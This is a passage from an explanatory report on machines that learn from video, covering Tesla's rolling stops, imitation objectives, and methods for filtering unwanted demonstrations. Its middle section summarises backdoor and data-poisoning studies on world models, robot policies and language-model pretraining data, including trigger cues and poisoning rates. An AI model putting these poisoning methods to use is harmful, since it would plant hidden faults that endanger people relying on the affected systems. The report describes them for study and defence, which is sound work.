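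Predicting where the camera will go next amounts to predicting what the driver will do. LFG's average error in the camera's change of position was 0.31 metres on one test set and 0.44 metres on another. A model that was also given the later frames had the same average errors, but was more accurate about rotation. If rolling past stop lines is common in the footage, LFG should pick up the habit, as the video predictors described earlier should, though Strong and colleagues did not test this.

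To turn LFG into a driving policy, the researchers froze it and trained a small planner on recorded trajectories from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. The table shows scores out of 100 after training on 1, 10 or 100 per cent of those trajectories. DINOv3 and π³ are other pretrained vision models. DiffusionDrive is a planner that uses three cameras and a laser scanner, while the others use one camera.

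| Method | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFG | 66.3 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| DINOv3 | 60.0 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| π³ | 56.2 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 64.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 |

LFG did as well with a tenth of the trajectories as DINOv3 did with all of them. Doubling the amount of plain video raised LFG's score from 66.3 to 76.6 when it had 1 per cent of the trajectories, but made almost no difference when it had all of them.

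The NAVSIM score combines measures of how well a planner avoids collisions, stays on the road, keeps safe distances, drives comfortably and makes progress. It does not measure whether the car obeys stop signs, so a planner that had learned to roll through them could still score well.

### A rolling stop that programmers wrote

Tesla's best-known rolling stops came from a software feature, not from copying anyone. According to the AI Incident Database's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a release in October 2020 introduced the feature, which let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. It worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop.

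Tesla discussed the feature with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in January 2022, then decided to disable it on 53,822 vehicles through a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions that the feature had caused.

Anyone with access to the code could read the conditions for this rolling stop, and engineers could remove it with one update. A network that has learned rolling stops from human driving contains no such written conditions. Engineers have to change the training data or objective to remove the behaviour, or add a separate check on what the car does.

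### Learning from customers' driving

Earlier versions of FSD followed rules that engineers had written in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describes the change to imitating human drivers. In a passage that Greenspun (2023) quotes, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says that the new network "learns from millions of examples of what humans have done". The team found that it worked poorly with fewer than a million video clips and very well after about 1.5 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla moved city driving to a fully neural system during 2024 and motorway driving at the end of September that year.

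Accounts of the book differ on how much footage the network had analysed by early 2023. The passage in Greenspun gives 10 million frames, while Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) gives 10 million clips, which would be far more footage.

Shroff said the system would not drive like an average driver, because Tesla used only examples in which people had handled the situation well. Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". That standard should exclude dangerous or jerky driving, but it may not exclude a smooth rolling stop at an empty junction, which few passengers would mind.

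Tesla also valued imitation partly because people bend rules sensibly. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* describes a demonstration in which a car drove around bins, debris and fallen traffic cones. It had learned from human examples to avoid obstacles even if it had to break some rules. A network has to use the same kind of examples to learn that it is reasonable to cross a lane marking to get past a fallen bin, but not to roll past a stop sign.

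Musk wanted every meeting to begin with the latest figure for miles per intervention, according to Tesla North. This measure could easily miss a copied habit, because a supervising driver who usually rolls through stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car does the same.

Tesla's training data seems to have contained few complete stops at stop signs. In August 2023, Musk broadcast a drive in a test version of the company's driving software with Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team. InsideEVs reports that Musk said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. According to Notebookcheck, Musk also said during the drive that barely 5 per cent of people come to a complete stop, and Elluswamy corrected the figure to 0.5 per cent.

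Notebookcheck describes the corrected figure as the share of drivers who stop completely at all stop signs. This could be much lower than the share of approaches that end in a complete stop. For example, a driver who stops completely at 95 per cent of stop signs has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of stopping completely at 100 in a row (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). The figure therefore doesn't show how many clips included a complete stop.

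### What copying does to 1,000 stop-sign approaches

How often a policy breaks a rule depends on both the drivers it copies and how it chooses its actions. All the rates in this part are invented. Suppose 1,000 approaches to a stop sign look the same to the camera, and drivers stop fully in 700 and roll through the other 300 at 5 miles an hour.

As in the earlier example of the quiet junction, behavioural cloning gives rolling a probability of 0.3. A policy can either sample its actions from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. LFG's planner does the second, proposing several paths and following the one with the highest confidence.

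Some networks instead output a single speed and learn by minimising the squared error. The average minimises that error, and here it is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 miles an hour. Such a policy would creep past the line every time, although no driver crossed it at that speed.

| How the policy chooses | Result if drivers roll 300 times | Result if drivers roll 600 times |
|---|---|---|
| Samples an action | About 300 rolls | About 600 rolls |
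| Takes the likeliest action | No rolls | 1,000 rolls |
| Outputs the average speed | 1,000 rolls at 1.5 mph | 1,000 rolls at 3 mph |

A policy that takes the likeliest action copies what most drivers do in each kind of situation it can distinguish. Suppose that 500 of the approaches are at quiet junctions, where drivers roll 300 times, and 500 are at busy ones, where they never do. Drivers roll on only 30 per cent of approaches overall. But if the policy can tell the two kinds of junction apart, it will roll on all 500 quiet approaches, which raises the total from 300 to 500.

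The training objective can also remove a habit. Write p for the drivers' probabilities and π for the policy's. Behavioural cloning minimises the first of these sums, and a mode-seeking objective minimises the second:

D(drivers ‖ policy) = Σ p log(p / π)

D(policy ‖ drivers) = Σ π log(π / p)

The first sum is large if the policy neglects something drivers do, and the second is large if the policy does something drivers rarely do. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, and the choice between them matters only if the policy is too simple to match the drivers' probabilities exactly.

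For example, suppose drivers stop fully 690 times, creep 10 times and roll 300 times. A very simple policy must always stop, always roll, or choose each of the three actions with equal probability. The table gives both sums.

| Policy | Cloning objective | Mode-seeking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | Infinite | 0.37 |
| Always roll | Infinite | 1.20 |
| One-third each | 0.44 | 0.96 |

Cloning selects the equal mixture, which creeps about 333 times in 1,000, even though drivers did so only 10 times. The mode-seeking objective selects the policy that always stops. If the numbers of stops and rolls were swapped, it would select the policy that always rolls, which is unlawful.

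Selecting good clips changes how often each behaviour appears in the training data, but the selection has to be very thorough when lawful examples are rare. If only 5 approaches in 1,000 end in a full stop, and graders remove nine-tenths of the 995 rolling stops, about 100 rolling stops remain and make up 95 per cent of the data. The graders would have to remove more than 990 of the 995 before full stops became the majority.

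### Keeping up with speeding traffic

In *Article 39*, a 2026 filing, Tesla asks European regulators to exempt FSD from parts of the driver-assistance rules. Tesla describes the system's core as a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". One of the filing's five requests is to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic.

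To support the request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly chosen samples from its European test cars. In every sample, FSD was exceeding the detected speed limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. In the 680 samples that remained after Tesla excluded slow traffic, FSD drove faster than the median speed of the surrounding vehicles 12 times and never drove faster than the fastest vehicle.

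Tesla argues that the adjustment corrects errors in the detected speed limit, which could otherwise make a car drive dangerously slowly in faster traffic. The analysis doesn't separate those errors from cases in which the detected limit was right and the traffic was speeding. It also can't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla selected only samples in which FSD was speeding.

A car that matches the median speed of the surrounding cars will exceed the limit whenever more than half of them do. However, the extra speed may not be a copied habit. Tesla's "vision max speed" function raises the car's permitted maximum, so at least part of the behaviour comes from a design decision.

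### Tesla's safety case

Tesla argues more broadly that cars using FSD crash less. Its comparison draws on nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in 2025. Depending on the type of road, cars using FSD had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, and 48 to 59 per cent fewer minor ones, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

Tesla acknowledges in the filing that this comparison separates types of road but doesn't account for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they may do so more often when driving is easy. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not as proof that FSD caused the difference. The figures also reflect the car and an attentive driver working together, since the driver can take over before a mistake becomes a crash.

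Tesla also reports that FSD caused no collisions in about a million miles of European testing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system that averaged three collisions per million miles would still have about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Tesla's trained operators also had no collisions in nearly 2 million miles of manual driving in the same programme.

Tesla used that manual driving to collect what it calls "Golden Manual" data, labelled examples for training the network. Hiring people to drive well avoids some of the problems of choosing clips from customers. Even with millions of cars on the road, Tesla still saw a need for purpose-made demonstrations.

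The collision figures leave out violations that end safely. Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities come closer to measuring them, because a test counted as failed if the safety driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. FSD failed 191 of 2,707 tests at stop signs (7.1 per cent) and 846 of 34,024 at traffic lights (2.5 per cent). Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. The results don't show how many failures were rolling stops, or whether the network had learned them from people.

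### The US investigation

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common complaints were that FSD drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Six of the reports describe cars that entered a junction against a red light and then crashed. The investigators also wanted to know whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

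NHTSA did not attribute the violations to imitation, and some details suggest other causes. Some complainants said FSD had failed to detect or display the correct state of the traffic light, which would be an error of perception. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla later took action. This suggests a problem with how FSD interpreted that junction more than a general tendency to run red lights. Copying is also a less obvious explanation for turning into oncoming traffic, which human drivers do much less often than rolling through a stop sign.

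### When the driver saw more than the camera

A traffic violation can be more dangerous when software copies it than when a person commits it. A driver may roll through a junction after checking through a gap in a hedge that the road is clear, while a camera mounted elsewhere on the car captures only the hedge.

Suppose drivers approach a stop sign 1,000 times, and the camera's view is the same each time. In 100 of these approaches, another car is coming, and every driver notices it and stops. In the other 900, drivers roll through 300 times. The policy cannot distinguish the two groups, so if it samples its actions at the drivers' overall rate, it rolls through in about 30 per cent of each. A count of rolling stops would show no change, because the total is still about 300, but about 30 of them now happen in front of an approaching car.

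Researchers use the term "imitation gap" for this difference between what the demonstrator and the learner can observe. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog. Driving at the demonstrator's speed would be dangerous, and the recordings contain no examples of the slower driving needed in fog.

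They first demonstrated the problem in a maze. The expert could always see the goal and went straight to it, while the learner could see only the cells around itself. Behavioural cloning failed because the learner needed to search for the goal and the expert had never shown it how. When both had the same view, cloning quickly reached the best possible performance.

The driving experiments used recordings of human drivers from Waymo, another self-driving company. Grislain and colleagues restricted what the learner could observe, then compared cloning alone with cloning plus reinforcement learning:

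L = L_cloning + 0.05 L_RL

The reinforcement learning part gave a penalty of 1 for each time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle, and a penalty of 1 for each time step off the road. The table shows the percentage of test runs with at least one such event.

| What the learner could observe | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalties | Off road, cloning | Off road, with penalties |
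|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recorded scene | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Everything within 6 metres | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Everything within 4 metres | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| A cone reaching 4 metres | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| The scene, with errors in its own position | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| The scene, with vehicles hidden at random | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The penalties reduced road departures in every condition, but had a smaller effect on collisions. These results support the researchers' explanation only in part, and less clearly than the maze results do. Limiting the view raised the collision rate under cloning, but two of the limited views led to fewer road departures than the full one. The penalties also helped when the learner could observe the whole recorded scene. Grislain and colleagues reply that even this scene leaves out things a driver perceives,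 such as the sound of a horn. Penalising crashes may also help any cloned policy, whether or not the learner perceives less than the driver did.

### Teaching the rule directly

A cloned policy learns about red lights only through their effect on the recorded paths. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tried to make the red-light rule more explicit in a vision-language-action model for driving by changing the training in two ways.

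The first change gives more weight to examples of braking and setting off. Hard braking occurs in only about 1.5 per cent of frames, so mistakes there hardly affect an average loss. The largest weight allowed is 15. If every hard-braking frame received it and all the others kept a weight of 1, hard braking would account for about 19 per cent of the total weight:

(15 × 15) / (15 × 15 + 985) ≈ 0.19 for every 1,000 frames

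The second change requires the model to predict whether a traffic light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the nearest stop line is. Existing perception software supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The part of the model that chooses the path can use the same internal information.

| Measure | Original model | Rule prediction only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
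| Crossed the line at red when the human waited (%) | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Stopped at green when the human drove on (%) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Error in speed at the stop line (m/s) | 0.816 | 0.773 | 0.712 |

The improvement at red lights was small, and the model became more likely to stop at green lights. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the difference. They also tested the model only on recordings, where it predicted a path but did not control the car.

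Both error rates count disagreements with the human driver, whether or not the driver obeyed the law. If the driver ran a red light and the model predicted the same, the first measure would not record an error. The training has a similar limitation, because the main loss still rewards the model for following the driver's path. Even a model that recognises every red light could learn that drivers sometimes ignore them.

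The extra weight for braking would do little about rolling stops either. It applies whenever a moving car is about to slow by more than 30 per cent, and a driver who rolls through a stop sign usually slows that much. If drivers stopped fully on only 5 of every 1,000 approaches, even a weight of 15 given to full stops alone would not be enough, because those stops would count as 75 against 995 rolls. As Sai Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

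A penalty of the kind that Grislain and colleagues used could do more, because it doesn't depend on how many drivers obeyed the rule. Let r be the probability of rolling and λ the penalty for each roll. With 995 rolls and 5 full stops in the data, the loss is

L(r) = −0.995 log r − 0.005 log(1 − r) + λr

Without a penalty, the best value of r is 0.995. Stopping becomes the more likely action once λ exceeds about 2, and r falls to about 0.1 when λ is 10. Grislain and colleagues penalised only collisions and leaving the road, so the penalty has not been tested on stop signs in real traffic. It would also require software that reliably detects when a stop sign applies to the car.

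## Planted and harmful footage: BadDreamer and deliberate misuse

People might also deliberately use video to teach machines unwanted behaviour. An attacker could plant altered clips in footage that someone else trains on, or a developer could train a machine on footage of a harmful act so that it repeats the act. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that planted clips can work, but there is much less evidence of anyone using plain video to teach a machine to do harm.

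### A rider who vanishes

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) tested planted clips on an open-source driving system with two parts. A world model receives four frames from the car's front camera and predicts the next four. An action module then uses the world model's internal description of that future to choose the car's path. In the test scenario, the attacker can add altered clips to the video used to fine-tune the world model, but cannot change the recorded paths used to train the action module.

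In the first four frames of each altered clip, a delivery rider in yellow comes towards the car. The next four frames come from the original recording, which has no rider. After training on enough of these clips, the world model learns to predict a clear road when such a rider appears.

The table gives the percentage of test scenes with the yellow rider in which each failure occurred.

| Altered clips in the training data | Rider missing from the predicted frames | Car drives on when it should slow or stop | Both |
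|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5% | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| 5% | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

Even without altered clips, the system lost the rider in nearly a fifth of the scenes. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the planted fault, because in scenes without the rider, the altered system's predicted frames and paths were slightly better than the clean system's.

The fault was mostly specific to the yellow rider. When 5 per cent of the clips were altered, a similar rider in blue caused both failures in 24.6 per cent of scenes, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 per cent. A developer who tested many kinds of rider might therefore notice something wrong even without knowing the exact cue.

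### Why clean action labels gave no protection

The action module depends on the world model for its view of the road:

H = F(past frames)

path = G(H, route)

F is the world model, H is its description of the future, and G is the action module. Correct recorded paths teach G to avoid a rider when H contains one and to continue when H describes a clear road. When the yellow rider appears, the altered F produces an H that describes a clear road, so G continues, as it learned to do. Training on these paths could not repair F, because F was frozen while G was trained.

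The figures in the table fit this explanation. With 2.5 per cent altered clips, the car drove on in about 81 per cent of the scenes where the rider vanished from the prediction (70.0 / 86.2), compared with about 66 per cent in the clean system (12.5 / 18.8). The action module was already likely to drive on when the rider vanished from the world model's prediction, and the altered clips made such predictions common.

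Many of the systems described earlier learn first from a lot of video and then from a small set of trusted demonstrations. This experiment suggests that training on the trusted set may not remove a fault learned in the first stage. However, Shuai and colleagues tested only one driving system with one kind of cue, and they compared predicted paths without letting the system drive.

### Faults in a downloaded world model

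An attacker could also publish a finished world model and wait for others to build on it. Developers often reuse models this way. DreamDojo, for example, began as an existing video generator.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied this case in simulation. The developer trains or runs their own controller on the downloaded model, using only clean data. When a visual cue appears, the model enters an internal state in which the attacker's chosen action seems to lead to the best future. The controller finds that action through its normal search for the best predicted outcome, without being given a rule that connects the cue to the action.

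On a simulated walking task, controllers trained with the corrupted model scored 961 without the cue and 42 with it. They took the attacker's action at every step where the cue was present. A controller trained with a clean model scored 940 either way, so the cue alone was harmless. On a task where an arm reaches for a target, a planner's success rate fell from 78 to 11 per cent. The corrupted model sometimes lowered performance without the cue as well. A four-legged walker trained with it scored 519, compared with 697 for one trained with a clean model.

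Three of the four corrupted models passed the checks a developer might run on clean data, and the fourth looked abnormal. Moderate further training on clean data did not remove the fault from the walker, which then scored 952 normally and 17 with the cue. Much more aggressive training removed the fault but cut the normal score to about 670.

Riaño and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker than Shuai and colleagues do, one who controls the whole training of the world model. Their results show what a corrupted model can do, but not whether a few planted videos could corrupt one in this way.

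### Attacks on demonstrations with recorded actions

Researchers have studied planted faults more thoroughly in demonstrations that include actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a small coloured patch to some of the pictures from a simulated driving game in which the demonstrator was accelerating, and left all the recorded actions correct. Altering 2.3 per cent of the data was enough to make the policy accelerate nearly every time the patch appeared. Without the patch, its average score was 839, compared with 841 for a policy trained on unaltered data.

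The harm depended heavily on when the patch appeared. The average score was still 795 when the patch appeared in 100 random frames of a run, but fell to −4,732 when it appeared at moments where the policy overwhelmingly favoured a different action. A safety test that shows a cue at random moments could therefore underestimate the danger.

Making a robot complete a task the attacker chose is much harder than making it fail its normal one. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered 1 per cent of the demonstrations for a vision-language-action model. In one set of simulated tasks, the model completed the attacker's task in 86.4 per cent of trials with the cue, and its normal task in 95.2 per cent without it. But the attacker also controlled the fine-tuning. Two earlier attacks, which mixed the altered demonstrations into ordinary training, succeeded in only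 7.6 and 14.8 per cent of trials. One of them still made the robot fail its normal task in 93.6 per cent of trials with the cue.

Huang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm trained on two altered demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials. *TMT* (2026) describes another test on a real robot, with an eggplant as the cue. The robot was told to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports that five altered recordings, a tenth of the dataset, could make an arm drop what it was lifting.

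These attackers need access to a dataset of robot or game recordings, or to the training itself. BadDreamer's clips contain no actions, so a supplier of plain driving video could plant them. An attack like the one on the driving game might also work with plain video if the video is pseudo-labelled. That attack leaves the actions correct, so an inverse dynamics model could label them and the policy could still learn to connect those actions with the patch. None of these studies tested this.

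### From an upload to a trained policy

Anyone can upload altered footage to a public video site, and companies that sell recordings or pay people to film themselves could also pass it on. Getting enough of it into a large training set would be harder. If an attack needed 2.5 per cent of the data, the attacker would have to supply 1,750 of OpenAI's 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, or 275,000 of Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours. Smaller fine-tuning sets, like the one in BadDreamer, would require far less, but developers usually choose that data more carefully.

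The number of altered clips may matter more than their percentage, however. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. If video models behave in the same way, a huge dataset offers little protection. BadDreamer's experiments varied the percentage of altered clips but not the size of the dataset, so they don't settle which matters more.

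Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would survive on its way into a training set. They simulated placing comments on web pages and multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first is the share of pages with comments, the second is the chance that the crawler's software keeps the comment, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. The result is about 0.13 per cent of all pages. The filters passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with ordinary ones. Later training on clean conversations weakened the effect, leaving less than 15 per cent of it in the larger models.

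There is no comparable estimate for video. OpenAI kept about a quarter of the Minecraft footage it found, while Paliwal and colleagues could use only 4 per cent of their clips. Those figures are for ordinary footage, and an attacker could make clips that are unusually clear and relevant. Filters for toxic content, such as MineDojo's, would not help much either, because a yellow rider on a road is not toxic.

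*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing how altered video could affect a robot policy. In its scenario, a company sells robot recordings that look safe but contain changes too subtle to see. The buyer gives the frames and a harmless instruction to a video generator, which produces new demonstrations. The hidden changes are meant to make the robot in the generated video do something dangerous, such as putting a knife on a plate that is going into a microwave.

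Across nine dangerous objects, the attack worked in an average of about 42 per cent of generated videos when the camera position was unfamiliar and the instruction vague. The average fell to about 4 per cent when the position was familiar and the instruction specific. The attacker also needed full access to the video generator.

Rathbun and colleagues could not complete the next step, in which an inverse dynamics model labels the generated video and a policy learns from it. In the videos, objects appeared from nowhere or the robot held them in impossible ways, and the inverse dynamics model performed poorly on the new scenes. Better tools could remove these obstacles. The researchers did complete a different attack on a simple simulated navigation task, where altering 5 per cent of the starting images planted a working backdoor.

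None of these experiments followed a clip from a public website through filtering and training to a finished policy. Each step looks plausible, but nobody has measured how likely the whole sequence is to succeed.

### Teaching harm on purpose

Learning from video may make deliberate misuse easier because ordinary video of violence, weapons handling or computer intrusion is more common than recordings that include the performer's actions, which are scarce. Once one machine has learned a skill, its developer can also copy the policy to many others at almost no cost.

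Combat sports offer some evidence about robots, though most of it does not involve video. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned boxing from about 30 minutes of motion capture of professional boxers. Half of that was mirrored copies, so the boxers supplied only about 15 minutes. This weakens the first part of the argument, because anyone who can hire a boxer and a motion-capture suit doesn't need web video. *HoloBoxing* (2026) describes a way to train a boxing humanoid in seven minutes on one graphics processor. HumanX, a system it cites, learns interaction skills from videos of people, which suggests that video could replace motion capture for some physical skills.

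The evidence for copying is stronger. *X-Box* (2026) describes a single set of network weights that can control four different humanoid robots as they box. Two of the robots fought in the real world without falling. This suggests that a developer would not have to retrain a harmful skill for every model of robot, although boxing in a ring is not an attack on a person.

Military use of humanoids is at an early stage. Tangermann (2026) reports in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company, has a $24 million Pentagon contract and has built about ten robots. According to Futurism's *Colonel Roboto*, a journalist who visited the company saw that its Phantom MK1 could hold pistols and shotguns. Using a weapon in combat is much harder than holding one, and the robot does not appear ready to use a gun on its own.

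Accounts differ on whether the robot's trials in Ukraine involved weapons. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes the trials as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, while the Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?* refers to reports of weapon-related testing there. The company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, expects to begin testing weapon options in 2027, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

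Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reports that the company's robot software relies on world models that analyse video and simulation data. The company says its newest control system learns by watching people and may need only 60 demonstrations for one operation. InternetUA does not say whether those demonstrations include recorded actions. None of these reports shows that a Phantom learned to handle a weapon from video, so there is little evidence for this form of misuse.

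### Which objections will last

The embodiment gap limits misuse because a robot can't simply copy a person. It is still a serious obstacle for delicate or forceful work, but it is already weaker for whole-body movements, as the boxing results show, and methods such as EgoScale are narrowing the gap for hands. It hardly applies to computer intrusion, because a person and a software agent use the same screen, mouse and keyboard. FDM-1's bug-finding demonstration shows a related ability, though the policy found the bug by exploring, not by copying an intruder.

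Video alone is also rarely enough. Most robots in the earlier experiments needed demonstrations with recorded actions, and someone who wants to cause harm would have to collect those too. This is less of an obstacle with methods that need fewer of these demonstrations, such as EgoScale and WALA. With a method like WALA, a trainer might need recorded actions only for harmless movements that resemble the harmful ones. Collecting them would still take a robot, time and skill, and that would be harder for an amateur than for an army.

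A stronger objection for now is that there are easier ways to cause the same harm. 404 Media reports in *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* that, according to Ukraine's president, drones and ground robots captured an enemy position without infantry. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) expects simpler wheeled machines to remain the better choice because of cost. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says in The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line* that the war has rewarded technology that is quick and cheap to produce.

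This objection depends more on the price of robots than on how they learn. Copying a policy costs almost nothing, but each copy needs a body, and the 100,000 military robots Pathak talks about are far more than about ten. The price may fall, since he says that parts for the next model cost half as much. The objection also has little bearing on cheap machines that learn from video themselves. For example, a wheeled vehicle could learn to navigate from driving footage, and a software agent needs no body.

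The last reply is that open data does a great deal of good. It lets small laboratories train useful robots and outsiders look for planted clips. Shuai, Riaño and their colleagues used publicly released models to find the weaknesses described above. These benefits grow as methods improve, but they don't make misuse any harder. Most of the benefit comes from footage of everyday work such as cooking, tidying and driving. Dataset makers could leave out footage of weapons training with little effect on those uses, although someone determined to train a robot on it could still find it on the web.

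## Learning what not to copy: filters, unwanted demonstrations and safety checks

A developer can try to stop a policy from copying unwanted behaviour when choosing the footage, during training, or just before the trained policy acts. Researchers developed most of these methods using demonstrations with recorded actions, so it is often unclear how well they would work on video without them.

### Choosing footage by conduct

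Filtering by conduct means judging what the person does, as Tesla's graders did. OpenAI's Minecraft filter checked only whether the picture was suitable.

Many automatic filters score each demonstration and discard the worst. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes one that removes a fixed fraction. A filter set to remove 10 per cent would discard 100 of 1,000 demonstrations, whether 5 or 500 were faulty. According to *CUPID* (2025), choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes leads to worse policies than choosing them at random. Its method estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the policy's success, so a careless shortcut that helps to finish the task could still score well.

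In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven scores on a simulated task in which a robot arm carries an object to a goal. In 40 per cent of the demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. Scores based only on the recorded actions could not reliably detect this. A score for smooth movement ranked faulty demonstrations above clean ones about three times in four. The best score compared each demonstration, including the path it followed, with its nearest neighbours in the dataset. It ranked a clean demonstration above a faulty one 86 per cent of the time.

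Detecting unwanted demonstrations well did not guarantee a good policy. Policies trained on the unfiltered data succeeded in 36.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 62.7 per cent for those trained only on clean demonstrations. The nearest-neighbour filter raised success to 48.0 per cent, less than half of the gain from using only clean demonstrations. Another filter, which ranked the pairs correctly 76 per cent of the time, raised it to only 37.3 per cent.

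A filter that flags unusual paths could probably work on video, but it would fail when misconduct is normal. If only 5 of 1,000 approaches to a stop sign end in a full stop, the filter might discard those lawful stops as unusual.

It might also discard recoveries from mistakes, which cloned policies need because their own errors take them into unfamiliar situations. Suppose a cup slips in 50 of 1,000 kitchen clips, and in 40 of these the person catches it or picks it up. Removing all 50 would discard only 5 per cent of the clips but all 40 recoveries. An editor could cut out the slip and keep what follows, but would first have to find when it happened.

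In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well vision-language models can spot drops and collisions in video of a simulated kitchen robot. A third of the 249 test runs were unsafe. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled every run safe, so it was right 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini was right 73 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 75 per cent after training on labelled examples. Even these figures may be too high, because for unsafe runs the researchers centred the sampled frames on the moment the danger began, which nobody would know in new footage.

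People also find some cases hard to judge. Two annotators labelled 600 runs, and Kim and colleagues left out 80 of them because the annotators had noted a difficulty, such as very light contact or several unsafe events. Only one person labelled each run, so Kim and colleagues did not measure how often two people would disagree.

### UNIQ: moving away from unwanted behaviour

Instead of deleting bad demonstrations, a developer can use them as examples of what to avoid. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, start with a set of demonstrations marked as unwanted and a larger, unlabelled set that mixes good and bad. Their training objective is

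min over π, min over r: E_bad[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)] − H(π) + ψ(r)

Here r is a learned reward, H measures how random the policy is, and ψ stops the rewards from growing without limit. Training lowers the reward for unwanted state–action pairs and raises it for the pairs the policy produces. This is equivalent to pushing the policy's distribution of state–action pairs as far as possible from the unwanted one, while keeping the policy varied. The policy and reward share one objective, unlike the policy and discriminator in GAIfO, which have opposing objectives.

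Being different from bad behaviour is not enough, since a car that never moves runs no stop signs. UNIQ therefore clones selected actions from the mixed set:

1. Two networks estimate τ(s, a), the frequency of a pair in the unwanted data divided by its frequency in the mixed data. If rolling past a particular line makes up 8 per cent of the unwanted data and 4 per cent of the mixed data, τ is 2. If stopping there makes up 1 and 4 per cent, τ is 0.25.
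2. The program learns Q(s, a), an estimate of future reward, from a loss that lowers the reward of pairs with a high τ.
3. The policy clones the mixed set, giving each action the weight exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the overall value of the state.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that move to goals or press buttons. The robots incur a cost when they violate a safety constraint. The table shows results with 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs in the mixed set. SafeDICE is an earlier method for the same problem. Return measures progress on the task.

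| Task | Cloning: return | Cloning: cost | SafeDICE: return | SafeDICE: cost | UNIQ: return | UNIQ: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 27.1 | 48.8 | 27.0 | 46.8 | 23.4 | 27.1 |
| Car, goals | 34.1 | 52.0 | 33.5 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 31.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 29.2 | 118.7 | 28.8 | 114.6 | 10.3 | 19.1 |
| Car, buttons | 21.0 | 191.4 | 21.4 | 198.1 | 5.1 | 65.8 |

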